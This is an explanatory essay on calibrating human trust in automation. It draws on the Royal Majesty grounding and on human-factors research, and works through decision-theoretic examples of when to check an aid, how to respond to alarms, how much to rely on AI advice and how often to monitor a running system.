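# Calibrating trust in automation when the failure rate is unknown

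## What it means to trust a machine the right amount

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, often for a person who could have done the job another way. Autopilots, alarms and diagnostic software are examples. Anyone who uses such a system has to decide how much to depend on it. People who depend on a bad system adopt its errors, while those who ignore a good one do worse than they need to. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, treat this largely as a problem of trust. They call a person's trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do.

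The idea that trust might matter between people and machines much as it does between people goes back at least to the engineer Thomas Sheridan in 1975. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gathered the research that followed into a widely used set of definitions. Most of them compare a person's trust with the system's capability, as if both could be measured directly. The people present often can't make this comparison because they don't know how often the system fails.

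### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston. The following night, in clear weather, it ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. The officers on watch believed the ship was about 17 miles away, in a marked deep-water lane. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

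The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a cable. The ship steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna had separated enough for the receiver to lose the signal. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as the ship's owner had configured it to do. Dead reckoning works out a position from an earlier one using the ship's speed and heading. The receiver's calculation made no allowance for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off course to the west-southwest.

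The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR, for a lost satellite solution and dead reckoning, on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console. It also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that flag. The autopilot kept steering by the false positions, and the radar map kept showing the ship on its planned track.

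The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed instrument, the two positions were essentially identical however far the ship had drifted from both, so the alarm could not detect the drift. The officers' hourly plots on the chart were no better as a check, because they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver.

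The NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had proved reliable for three and a half years. Their experience with the alarm also gave them reason to believe the display. When the GPS produced erratic positions, which the crew called "chopping", the map jumped about and the alarm usually went off. A silent alarm was therefore decent evidence that the failures they had met before weren't happening, but it was no evidence about the failure they now had.

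The instrument misled the officers, but they were also careless. The ship carried a second receiver, Loran-C, which used land-based radio stations and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. The second officer told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not. He also took no action when the lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none and, later, blue and white water dead ahead. The official probable cause includes the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to these cues.

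### Trust, reliance and the failure rate

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output or leaving it to act unchecked. Other writers have defined trust as the state of being vulnerable, or as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which was the most widely used definition of trust between people when Lee and See wrote. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude for a practical reason: if trust simply meant reliance, there would be no way to describe a person who has one without the other. In the model they borrow from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, but other things can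 intervene at each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. A hurried operator might also accept the output of a system she distrusts.

People's trust in a machine and their use of it may differ widely. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would decide their reward, which was fifty cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials. Among the students who had learned that the detector was far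 more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. Yet in one of the paper's experiments, where students explained their choices in writing, only 23% justified rejecting the detector by saying that they trusted it less than themselves. Written justifications are not a very good measure of attitudes, and some of the others may have distrusted the detector without saying so. Still, the choices alone are far from enough evidence that every student who rejected the detector distrusted it.

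A person can also misjudge the stakes. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists inaccurate estimates of the options' utilities among the causes of bad decisions about automation. These utilities are how good or bad it would be to use the machine or do without it. Someone could correctly estimate how often a system errs and still rely on it too much because they underestimate the harm an error would do.

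The system's side of the comparison needs equal care. Let the *failure rate*, written θ, be the probability that the system is wrong on one case of a stated kind. Its *reliability* is then 1 − θ, so a system that errs in 3% of such cases has a reliability of 97%. The kind of case has to be stated because the same equipment can have very different failure rates in different conditions. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver with a satellite signal and the same receiver without one are, for this purpose, almost two different instruments, and the three and a half years of good service told the officers mainly about the first. (For a system that runs continuously, as the receiver did, it is often more natural to count faults per hour. That quantity is the *fault rate*, λ.)

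Trust and reliability can be compared directly only if they are on the same scale. A questionnaire rating of "moderate trust" is neither above nor below 97% reliability. One solution is to treat trust as a probability, defined as the reliability a person expects from the system in a given situation. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman did this in a 1998 model described by Dzindolet and colleagues. This definition leaves out the emotional part of trust, which Lee and See thought was large, but it makes it possible to measure the gap between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability.

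### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use *calibration* for the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. They plot trust against capability, with a well-calibrated person on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and points below it represent what they call distrust, where trust falls short.

*Resolution* is the degree to which trust varies with capability. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right 99% of the time on clear scans, 90% on average ones and 60% on blurred ones, and a user expects it to be right 85%, 83% and 81% of the time. If the three kinds of scan are equally common, her average expectation is exactly right, at 83%, but this average hides poor resolution. Her trust varies by only four percentage points while the aid's reliability varies by 39, so she trusts it too little on clear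 scans and far too much on blurred ones.

*Specificity* concerns what a person's trust attaches to. Trust has high *functional* specificity when it reflects the capabilities of a system's particular functions and modes, rather than only the system as a whole. It has high *temporal* specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, rather than only long-term ones. The trust of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had little of either. They trusted "the GPS" as a whole, although its capability depended on which mode it was in. Their trust, built over years of experience, did not change when the receiver's capability collapsed within an hour of the ship leaving port.

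### Misuse and disuse

These terms describe trust. For reliance the usual vocabulary comes from a 1997 review by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, an engineer at Honeywell. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation *misuse*, and its neglect or underuse *disuse*. Misuse can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse, they write, commonly comes from alarms that go off falsely, often because the designer set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger was. (They keep a further word, *abuse*, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard to its effect on the people who must work with it.)

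Dzindolet and colleagues judge reliance on an aid against a rational decision-maker, who relies on it when doing so will maximise gains or minimise losses and ignores it otherwise. Misuse is relying on the aid when that person would not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when that person would. These definitions are clear but surprisingly easy to depart from in practice. In another soldier-detection experiment, the same researchers showed students the detector's verdict before they answered. They measured misuse as the probability that a student erred when the detector was wrong (0.27) and disuse as the probability that a student erred when the detector was right (0.13), and concluded that misuse was more common.

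But a student might have a detector that is right 90% of the time, do no better than that unaided, and be unable to tell when it is wrong. Always following the detector might well be her best policy, yet on these measures she would score 1 for misuse, the worst possible, and 0 for disuse. The misuse measure captures the harm done by following the aid when it is wrong, and even a sensible policy of reliance will do some of that harm. An accident by itself also cannot show that somebody relied too much. In the case of the *Royal Majesty*, the charge of over-reliance rests on the checks the officers omitted and the warnings they did not act on.

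### Two standards for calibrated trust

The phrase "calibrated trust" has a similar ambiguity, since it can easily shift between two meanings. Under the *objective standard*, trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual failure rate. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) gives a strict version of this usual definition, following Muir's early work, in which trust is optimal when it corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. But one might also reasonably want a user's trust to match what her evidence supports about the failure rate, which is the *evidential standard*.

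When the user knows the failure rate, it does no harm to confuse trust that fits her evidence with trust that fits the actual failure rate. Suppose she knows that an aid is wrong in 5% of cases of a certain kind, and knows nothing that sets the present case apart from the others. Her evidence then supports expecting an error with a probability of 5%, which is also the actual rate, so trust that meets one standard meets the other.

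Now suppose she does not know that the aid's error rate is 10%. She carefully checks 20 of its diagnoses, chosen at random, and finds every one correct. If errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so roughly one in eight users who did the same would also find no errors. Unless she already had strong grounds for suspicion, she will now expect errors in fewer than 10% of cases. She therefore overtrusts the aid by the objective standard, even though her trust is justified by the evidential standard. A colleague who guesses 10% without checking any diagnoses has trust that matches the aid's reliability, but no evidence to justify it.

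Harm depends on how often the system actually fails, regardless of what anyone had reason to think, so a designer or investigator who has measured θ will want to know how far users' trust departs from it. A user cannot apply that standard herself, because she would already have to know the failure rate. She can at least try to follow the evidential standard, although following it does not guarantee that she will be right about the system in front of her.

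The evidential standard does not seem to excuse carelessness, even though a person who never checks a machine never acquires evidence she could be accused of ignoring. If she has not looked for failures, having no evidence of them does not support high trust. Whether she should have looked is a separate question, which depends on how burdensome checking would have been.

It is harder to say what a person's evidence includes. At half past one on the first afternoon, an officer on the *Royal Majesty* had years of good GPS positions behind him and had not yet been back to the chart room. His trust in the GPS already failed the objective standard but arguably met the evidential one. That became much less clear once he had copied a position from the receiver, because its screen also showed the letters SOL and DR. The officers knew what the letters meant, yet every watch officer testified that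 he had not seen them. They may have met the evidential standard for some hours more if evidence is only what a person has noticed, but not if it includes what was in plain view on an instrument they were reading. Under either definition, they had failed both standards by the next evening, when the lookouts were reporting lights that should not have been there.

### A worked example

A simpler example than a ship lets us put numbers on these questions. An automated aid diagnoses a patient from test results and is wrong with probability θ. The user can accept the diagnosis or check it. Checking incurs a loss of 1 unit, which might represent a few minutes of a specialist's time. It always reveals an error if there is one, and the user then corrects the diagnosis with no further loss. Accepting a correct diagnosis incurs no loss, while accepting a wrong one incurs a loss of 100 units.

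The user's trust is the probability she assigns to the diagnosis being right, and her reliance is her decision to accept it without checking. Misuse is accepting the diagnosis when checking would have had the lower expected cost, and disuse is checking when accepting would have. She knows the fixed costs of 1 and 100, but she may or may not know θ.

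## When to rely on a system whose failure rate is known

If the user in the diagnosis example knows the aid's failure rate, θ, she can work out whether to check its diagnoses. Her loss averages 100θ units if she accepts a diagnosis without checking it, and is always 1 unit if she checks. She should therefore accept when θ is below 1% and check when it is above 1%. At exactly 1%, the two choices are equally good. With a failure rate of 0.5%, her average loss from accepting is half her loss from checking, and with a failure rate of 3%, it is three times as large.

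More generally, if a check costs c and an accepted error costs L, the threshold is c/L. In the example, an accepted error costs 100 units, and an aid that is right 97% of the time is not reliable enough to accept unchecked. If an error cost 10 units instead, the threshold would be 10%, and she should accept everything the same aid produced. If an error cost 10,000 units, she should check even an aid that was right 99.9% of the time. How reliable an aid must be before someone can depend on it is therefore determined by what errors and checks cost.

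The example also assumes that a check finds every error. If the user misses half of them, a check saves her only 50θ units on average, and the threshold rises to 2%. Other things being equal, a user who is bad at finding errors should check less often than one who is good at it, because her checks take just as long and achieve less.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

In the example a person backs up the machine, but sometimes a designer has to choose one or the other, for instance to watch an engine for failures. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for this choice based on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The designer has to know how often the person and the machine would each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. She also needs the costs of wrong decisions,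 the benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. This probability is often called the *base rate*, the share of cases in which there is really something to detect.

These inputs are enough to derive the criterion. Let p be the base rate, m the probability of missing a failure that is there, and f the probability of a false alarm when there is none. Let M and F be the losses from a miss and from a false alarm, each compared with the correct decision. A detector's expected loss per case is then

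pmM + (1 − p)fF

and the job should go to whichever detector has the lower figure.

Suppose a machine misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy cases, while a person misses 25% of failures but raises a false alarm in only 1% of healthy cases. If failures occur in 1% of cases, the machine is wrong in 5% of all cases and the person in about 1.2%. But the machine still has the lower expected loss if a miss is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, as it easily could be for an engine. If failures occur in 10% of cases and both detectors' miss and false-alarm rates stay the same, the machine has the lower expected loss once a miss is more than about 1.8 times as harmful.

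### How a good alarm can usually be wrong

How often an alarm is right also depends on the base rate. Suppose the same machine, with a hit rate of 95% (the share of faults it detects) and a false-alarm rate of 5%, examines 10,000 cases, of which 1%, or 100, contain a fault. It sounds the alarm for 95 of the faults and for 495 of the 9,900 healthy cases. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, so an alarm is right about 16% of the time. Silence is far more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 cases in which the machine stays silent contain a fault.

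People often put too much weight on a particular cue and too little on the base rate. Goodie and Fantino observed this even in people who had learned both from hundreds of trials. The ambiguity of "accuracy" probably makes this error more likely. The machine in the example gives the right verdict in 95% of cases, but only 16% of its alarms are right, and people can quote whichever figure suits them. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem with its Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. A technical note reports that the software's accuracy can come out very high or very low depending on the method of analysis.

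Whether an operator should ignore an alarm that is wrong five times out of six again depends on the costs. Suppose a response costs 1 unit and ignoring a real fault costs 100. Ignoring an alarm then costs about 16 units on average, so the operator should respond to every one. When the alarm is silent, the chance of a fault is about 0.05%, so a check would cost 1 unit and save only about 0.05 units on average. The alarm is therefore useful even though most of its warnings are false. If ignoring a real fault cost only 5 units, the operator should ignore every warning, and the alarm would be useless to her.

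Base rates can be much lower for real alarms. Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock, in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), consider a car's collision-warning system that detects 99.23% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5% of other events. One alarm in six is true if one event in a thousand would lead to a collision, and one in 50 is true if only one event in ten thousand would.

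Parasuraman and Hancock think that the chance of an alarm being true should be well above one half, because drivers will otherwise stop attending to it. They show that designers can raise this chance by making the system require more evidence before it gives a warning. At a base rate of one in a thousand, this can make 80% of alarms true, but their equations imply that the detection rate then falls to roughly 93%. In a million events with 1,000 impending collisions, the system would give about 4,800 fewer false alarms and miss about 64 more collisions. For a driver who would have responded to every warning, the change is worthwhile only if a missed collision does less than about 75 times as much harm as a false alarm, and real collisions probably do much more harm than that. The case for the change therefore depends on the prediction that drivers won't respond to every warning.

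This is a prediction about psychology, and the experiments don't all put the limit at a half. In one by Getty and colleagues in 1995, people still mostly responded promptly when 39% of alarms were true, but became markedly slower when only 25% were. It seems safe to say that a designer can't choose the setting by looking at the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor together with the person who responds to it. They found that the setting that gives the monitor alone its best balance of detections and false alarms is not the best one for the two together. The user also bears the consequences of errors, but according to Ugarov and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, designers have had no guidance on how users weigh missed dangers against false alarms, beyond the assumption that they weigh them equally.

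### Why reliance should not be proportional to reliability

When a system is right 80% of the time and its user has no other information, she will be right more often if she always follows it than if she follows it 80% of the time. Suppose the system is an aid for a two-way choice, such as whether a part is defective. If she always follows the aid, she is right 80% of the time. If she follows it in 80% of cases, picked at random, and gives the opposite answer in the rest, she is right when she follows a correct answer or reverses a wrong one. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, which is 12 percentage points lower.

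The diagnosis example has the same structure. If the user accepts a fraction r of the diagnoses at random and checks the others, her average loss is 100θr + (1 − r). This is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at one end, and she should accept everything or check everything. (A mixture does just as well only at θ = 1%, where the line is flat.) This result assumes that she can't tell one case from another and that she already knows θ, so she has no reason to check a few cases to learn it.

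In practice, people often do something close to *probability matching*, which psychologists first studied in simple guessing games. One of two lights came on more often than the other, and people guessed that light about as often as it appeared. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009) found that people kept matching when money was at stake and there was no pattern to find, which weakens the defence that they match because they are looking for patterns in the sequence. When the experimenters described the strategy of always choosing the more likely outcome, many of the matchers rated it as better than their own. Matching therefore looks more like an unexamined intuition than a considered policy.

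People respond to alarms in a similar way. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding manual task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all of them or to none, in line with the expected-value calculation.

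The students in that experiment were in a position similar to that of a crew with a remote smoke detector, who must decide whether to respond without seeing the raw data, but many operators can check the data. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in all, in which the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not verify alarms and at most half of the alarms were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. The effect shrank dramatically when they could check alarms against other data. Making verification more laborious did not bring it back, although the workload of an additional task did have an influence. A person who can check a doubtful alarm no longer has to choose between obeying it and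 ignoring it, and the main drawback is often the time and effort that checking takes.

The accuracy a person loses by matching also depends on what she does when she doesn't follow the aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether an image made of random dots contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The task was hard because the mix was 52% to 48%. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven mathematical models of how a person and an aid might combine their answers. In the "best decides" model, the more accurate of the two always makes the decision. In the probability-matching model, the person defers to the aid with a probability equal to its reliability, and otherwise uses her own judgement. In the coin-flip model, disagreements are settled at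 random.

A person who is right 80% of the time by herself would be right 93% of the time if she always followed the aid. Under the matching model she would be right about 92% of the time, only about one percentage point less, because when she doesn't follow the aid she uses her own decent judgement instead of reversing its answer. Under the coin-flip model the figure is 86.5%. The best of the seven models weights the strength of each party's evidence, so it can be more accurate than the aid alone. Bartlett and McCarley found that their participants' ability to tell the two kinds of image apart came closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models, well short of the ideal, which amounts to disuse of a very good aid.

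### The 70% cutoff

A reliability of about 70% became well known as the level below which automation is not worth having, even though much depends on the consequences of errors. The figure comes from a 2007 analysis in which the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments on imperfect diagnostic aids. They estimated the reliability at which people with an aid did no better than people without one. The aids tended to help above that level and do harm below it.

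The estimate had a standard error of 14 percentage points. A conventional 95% interval therefore runs from about 43% to about 97%, a range that includes both aids worse than a coin flip on a two-way choice and aids that are nearly perfect. Wickens also gives a slightly higher threshold, around 75%, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), which adds that people may keep depending on an aid below that point even though they would do better to ignore it.

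An ideal user can never do worse with an aid than without one if consulting it takes no time or attention, because she can always disregard it. If people do worse with a 60% reliable aid, they are either relying on it when they shouldn't or giving it attention they need for something else. So the cutoff describes how people in certain experiments used their aids. It is a useful warning for designers, but a particular user can't decide from it whether to rely on a particular system.

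Some experiments have found that aids below 70% reliability still improved performance, so the cutoff isn't a law about people either. This is to be expected, since an aid that is right 65% of the time can help a person who would be right 55% of the time without it. An aid that picks the correct fault out of ten possibilities 60% of the time could save a mechanic hours. The alarm in the earlier example was worth obeying when only 16% of its warnings were true. These figures are all below the cutoff, but "reliability" means something different in each case.

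### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

A user who can tell some kinds of case from others can do much better than one who knows only the overall failure rate. Suppose the diagnostic aid is wrong in 0.5% of ordinary cases, which make up 90% of the total, and in 8% of unusual ones. Its overall failure rate is 1.25%, so a user who knows only that figure should check every case, at a cost of 1 unit each. A user who can recognise the unusual cases should check those and accept the rest, which lowers the average cost to 0.55 units per case. She relies on the aid in 90% of cases, but this isn't probability matching, because she decides which cases to check by a difference she can see between them.

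Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two parts of good reliance: how often a person follows a system, and whether she follows it in the right cases. They consider a task in which a person first forms her own answer, then sees the recommendation of an AI system, and then decides. They define her *reliance level* as the probability that she goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from her own answer. (When the two agree, her final answer can't show whom she was following.)

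They then imagine a rational decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers, with the same payoffs, and knows how the cases, the person's answers and the AI's answers are statistically related. Her score when she must always choose the person's answer or always choose the AI's is the *rational baseline*. Her score when she can look at each case before choosing is the *rational benchmark*. Her level of reliance in this second situation is the appropriate one. A real person over-relies if they rely on the AI more than she does, and under-relies if they rely on it less.

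An example shows how the framework divides up a person's losses. Suppose the person and the AI disagree in 100 cases of a two-way choice, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 90% of the 60 cases that are of a recognisable kind, and in 30% of the other 40. Always following the AI gives 54 + 12 = 66 correct answers and always following the person gives 34, so the baseline is 66. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in the first kind of case and the person in the second, which gives 54 + 28 = 82 correct answers and makes 60% the appropriate level of reliance.

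Now suppose a real participant follows the AI in 70 of the 100 cases, 50 of the first kind and 20 of the second. She can expect 66 correct answers, 16 fewer than the benchmark. To see how much of this comes from relying too often, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score anyone could reach by following the AI 70 times. That score is 78, reached by following it in all 60 cases of the first kind and only 10 of the second. The participant's excess reliance therefore accounts for 4 of the lost answers, called the *reliance loss*. The other 12 are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both figures by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which makes different experiments easier to compare.

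Measuring losses in payoffs also separates minor errors in reliance from serious ones. If the person and the AI are equally uninformative, any reliance level gives about the same score, so there is little reason to criticize somebody for relying 90% of the time when the ideal was 50%. Similarly, in the diagnosis example, accepting everything from an aid with a failure rate of 1.1% is misuse, but it loses only a tenth of a unit per case, compared with 9 units per case for an aid with a failure rate of 10%.

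Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with an AI whose accuracy was set close to their own. Teams of person and AI outperformed either alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suggested that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants relied on it more than was optimal in every condition, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. If that is right, lowering their general trust in the AI would have achieved almost nothing, and they needed help telling which of its answers to doubt.

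The ideal decision-maker may in effect know the answers, because each case in tasks of this sort can have a unique combination of features, and the main calculation takes her probabilities from the same data on which it scores her. This exaggerates the room for improvement and probably attributes too much of it to poor discrimination, since some of the AI's errors may have been impossible for anyone to detect. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives an upper bound, and report that a more conservative one, which groups similar cases together, supported the same conclusions. Still, although the participants chose the wrong cases, even an attentive participant may not have been able to identify the right ones.

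### What experiments count as appropriate reliance

Most experiments use a simpler standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI from people's behavior, and found that researchers had not settled on one set of measures. They start from a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

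Twenty of the studies used a sequential procedure, in which people decide in more than one step. If participants answer both before and after seeing the advice, an experimenter can count how often those who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often those who were right at first resisted incorrect advice. This is better than counting agreement with the AI, because a person who agrees may have reached the same answer independently. But the standard still depends on whether the advice was correct, which participants did not know when they decided.

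The two approaches differ on whether a person who follows an accurate system every time is relying on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis accept that she may perform better this way, but say her reliance is not appropriate because she is merely complying. For Guo and colleagues, her reliance is appropriate if nothing she can see would justify an exception. They found something close to this case when they reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was consistently better at this than the participants, and even the rational decision-maker gained only marginally from also seeing the participants' answers. Anyone who always followed the AI would therefore have done about as well as possible, despite accepting all its errors.

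Guo and colleagues have the stronger argument about what a person should do. Accepted errors alone don't show that anybody relied too much on the system, and the same is true of Dzindolet and colleagues' measure of misuse. The outcome-based measures are good for testing whether people can catch a system's mistakes, which matters when deciding whether to put a person in charge of a dangerous machine.

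### What the calculations require

The calculations in this section need different inputs.

| Decision | What one has to know |
|---|---|
| Accept an output or check it | The failure rate for that kind of case; the cost of a check; the loss from an accepted error; the share of errors that a check finds |
| Give a detection task to a person or a machine | The miss and false-alarm rates of both; the base rate; the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions |
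| Respond to an alarm or ignore it | The alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate; the base rate; the cost of responding; the loss from ignoring a real fault |
| Follow one's own answer or an AI's | How often each is right, given the features of the case and the two answers; the payoffs |

Every row contains some version of the system's failure rate, which is easy to know in the laboratory. Manzey and colleagues varied how often there was a fault to detect so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their alarms were true. Bartlett and McCarley gave their participants an aid that was right 93% of the time. Seven of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, whose errors an experimenter can set in advance. Even when the AI is real, the experimenter usually has the correct answer to every question and can count the mistakes. She can therefore calculate exactly how far each participant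 fell short of the ideal. The participants often could not have calculated that ideal themselves, since they may have seen only a few dozen cases.

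## How often to monitor, and the dispute over complacency

An aid that diagnoses patients gives one output at a time, and its user can decide whether to trust each as it arrives. A navigation receiver or chemical plant controller runs for days, and a fault can begin at any moment and go unnoticed, so its supervisor has to decide how often to check it. If she knows the fault rate, λ, and the costs, she can calculate the best interval between checks.

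### The best interval between checks

Suppose faults begin at random, at a rate of λ per hour, and each does h units of harm per hour until the operator finds it. She checks every T hours. Each check is as bad as c units of harm and always reveals any fault present, which she repairs at once.

The checks cost her c/T units per hour. The chance of a fault during any one interval is about λT, provided that this is a small number. A fault is as likely to begin early in the interval as late, so on average it runs for T/2 hours before she finds it and does hT/2 units of harm. The expected harm per interval is therefore λT × hT/2. Dividing by the T hours of the interval gives λhT/2 per hour, and her total cost per hour is about

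c/T + λhT/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/λh)

If each check causes a loss of 1 unit, faults occur once per 100 hours (λ = 0.01), and each hour a fault goes undetected causes a loss of 50 units, the best interval between checks, T, is 2 hours. The operator then loses half a unit per hour to checking and half a unit per hour to undetected faults. These two losses are always equal at the best interval.

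Because of the square root, the interval changes more slowly than the fault rate. If the system had 100 times fewer faults, she should check it a tenth as often, every 20 hours, and she should stop checking altogether only if it never failed.

The formula also assumes that a check finds every fault. Suppose each check has only a 50% chance of finding an existing fault. In the diagnosis example, a user whose checks missed half the errors had reason to check less often. Here the user has reason to check more often, because a fault missed at one check is still there at the next. A fault now goes undetected for an average of 1.5T hours instead of 0.5T, and the best interval falls from 2 hours to about 1 hour 9 minutes. But checking more often helps only if each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. More frequent plots would not have helped the officers on the *Royal Majesty*,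 because they would all have come from the same faulty receiver.

The receiver's fault also didn't cause a steady amount of harm per hour. It caused none for more than a day, and then the ship ran aground. When harm comes all at once, preventing it depends on making a good check between the fault and the hazard, so a navigator should compare her instruments more often as she nears the shoals.

### What a wrong fault rate costs

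An operator who believes the fault rate is k times lower than it is will make the interval between her checks √k times too long. This divides her checking cost by √k and multiplies the harm from undetected faults by √k. Since the two are equal at the optimal interval, her total cost is (√k + 1/√k)/2 times the minimum.

If the operator of the running system believes the failure rate is a quarter of its true value, she checks every 4 hours instead of every 2, and her loss rises only from 1 unit per hour to 1.25. In the diagnosis example, a user who made the same error, taking a failure rate of 2% for 0.5%, would accept everything and double her loss. The operator's loss grows less because she still checks, though not quite often enough.

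Larger errors in the estimated failure rate lead to much larger losses. If the operator believes a rate 100 times too low, she checks every 20 hours and loses about 5 units per hour, five times the minimum. (The exact ratio is about 4.7, because the approximation is slightly off for so long an interval.) Overestimating the rate by a factor of 100 is just as bad, since she then checks every 12 minutes and loses 5 units per hour to checks that almost never find anything.

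Checking too often is easier to notice than checking too rarely. An operator who checks every 12 minutes notices the burden on the first day, but one who checks every 20 hours has a 37% chance of having no faults in her first 100 hours. If that happens, all five of her checks will seem to confirm that the system is excellent. Checking can also help an operator learn the fault rate, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

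### Sampling theory and the "eutactic" operator

Psychologists studied the same problem using instruments whose readings change constantly. Claude Shannon's sampling theorem, from communication theory, applies to signals that have a maximum frequency, called their *bandwidth*. If the bandwidth is W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. Someone monitoring a needle whose fastest fluctuation takes 20 seconds therefore needs to read it every 10 seconds.

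John Senders, an engineering psychologist, proposed that people who watch several dials divide their looks in this way. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, set out to verify results that rested on a single study from 1954. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, describes the experiment. Observers watched four voltmeters, each driven by random noise of a different bandwidth, and pressed a button when a voltage passed a limit. At first their scanning patterns varied widely, and a beginner might go round the display clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theorem predicts.

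Moray, a psychologist who became the leading critic of research on complacency, took this to mean that the observers had formed an internal model of how each meter behaved, mostly without being aware of it. If so, people can learn a near-optimal schedule from experience alone. The finding has exceptions. Hamilton used a closely related task and did not get the same result. He suggested that people match the theorem only when they are working near their limit, and otherwise follow conscious strategies, which do less well. In a 1973 experiment by Moray and two colleagues, people controlled the rate of presentation themselves and settled into looking at fixed intervals.

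The theorem is also a demanding standard for someone who only needs to know whether a needle has crossed a line. If she has just seen a slow needle in the middle of its range, she can safely wait longer before looking again than if it had been near the limit. Senders and colleagues extended their theory to cover this *conditional sampling*, in which the time to the next look depends on the last reading, but they warned that their more elaborate ideas had not yet been tested.

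In 2003 Moray classified operators by how often they sample a system compared with the optimal schedule. A *complacent* operator samples less often than is optimal, a *sceptical* operator samples more often, and a *eutactic* operator, from Greek roots meaning "good order", follows the optimal schedule exactly. These definitions are clear, but nobody can apply them without first working out the optimal schedule.

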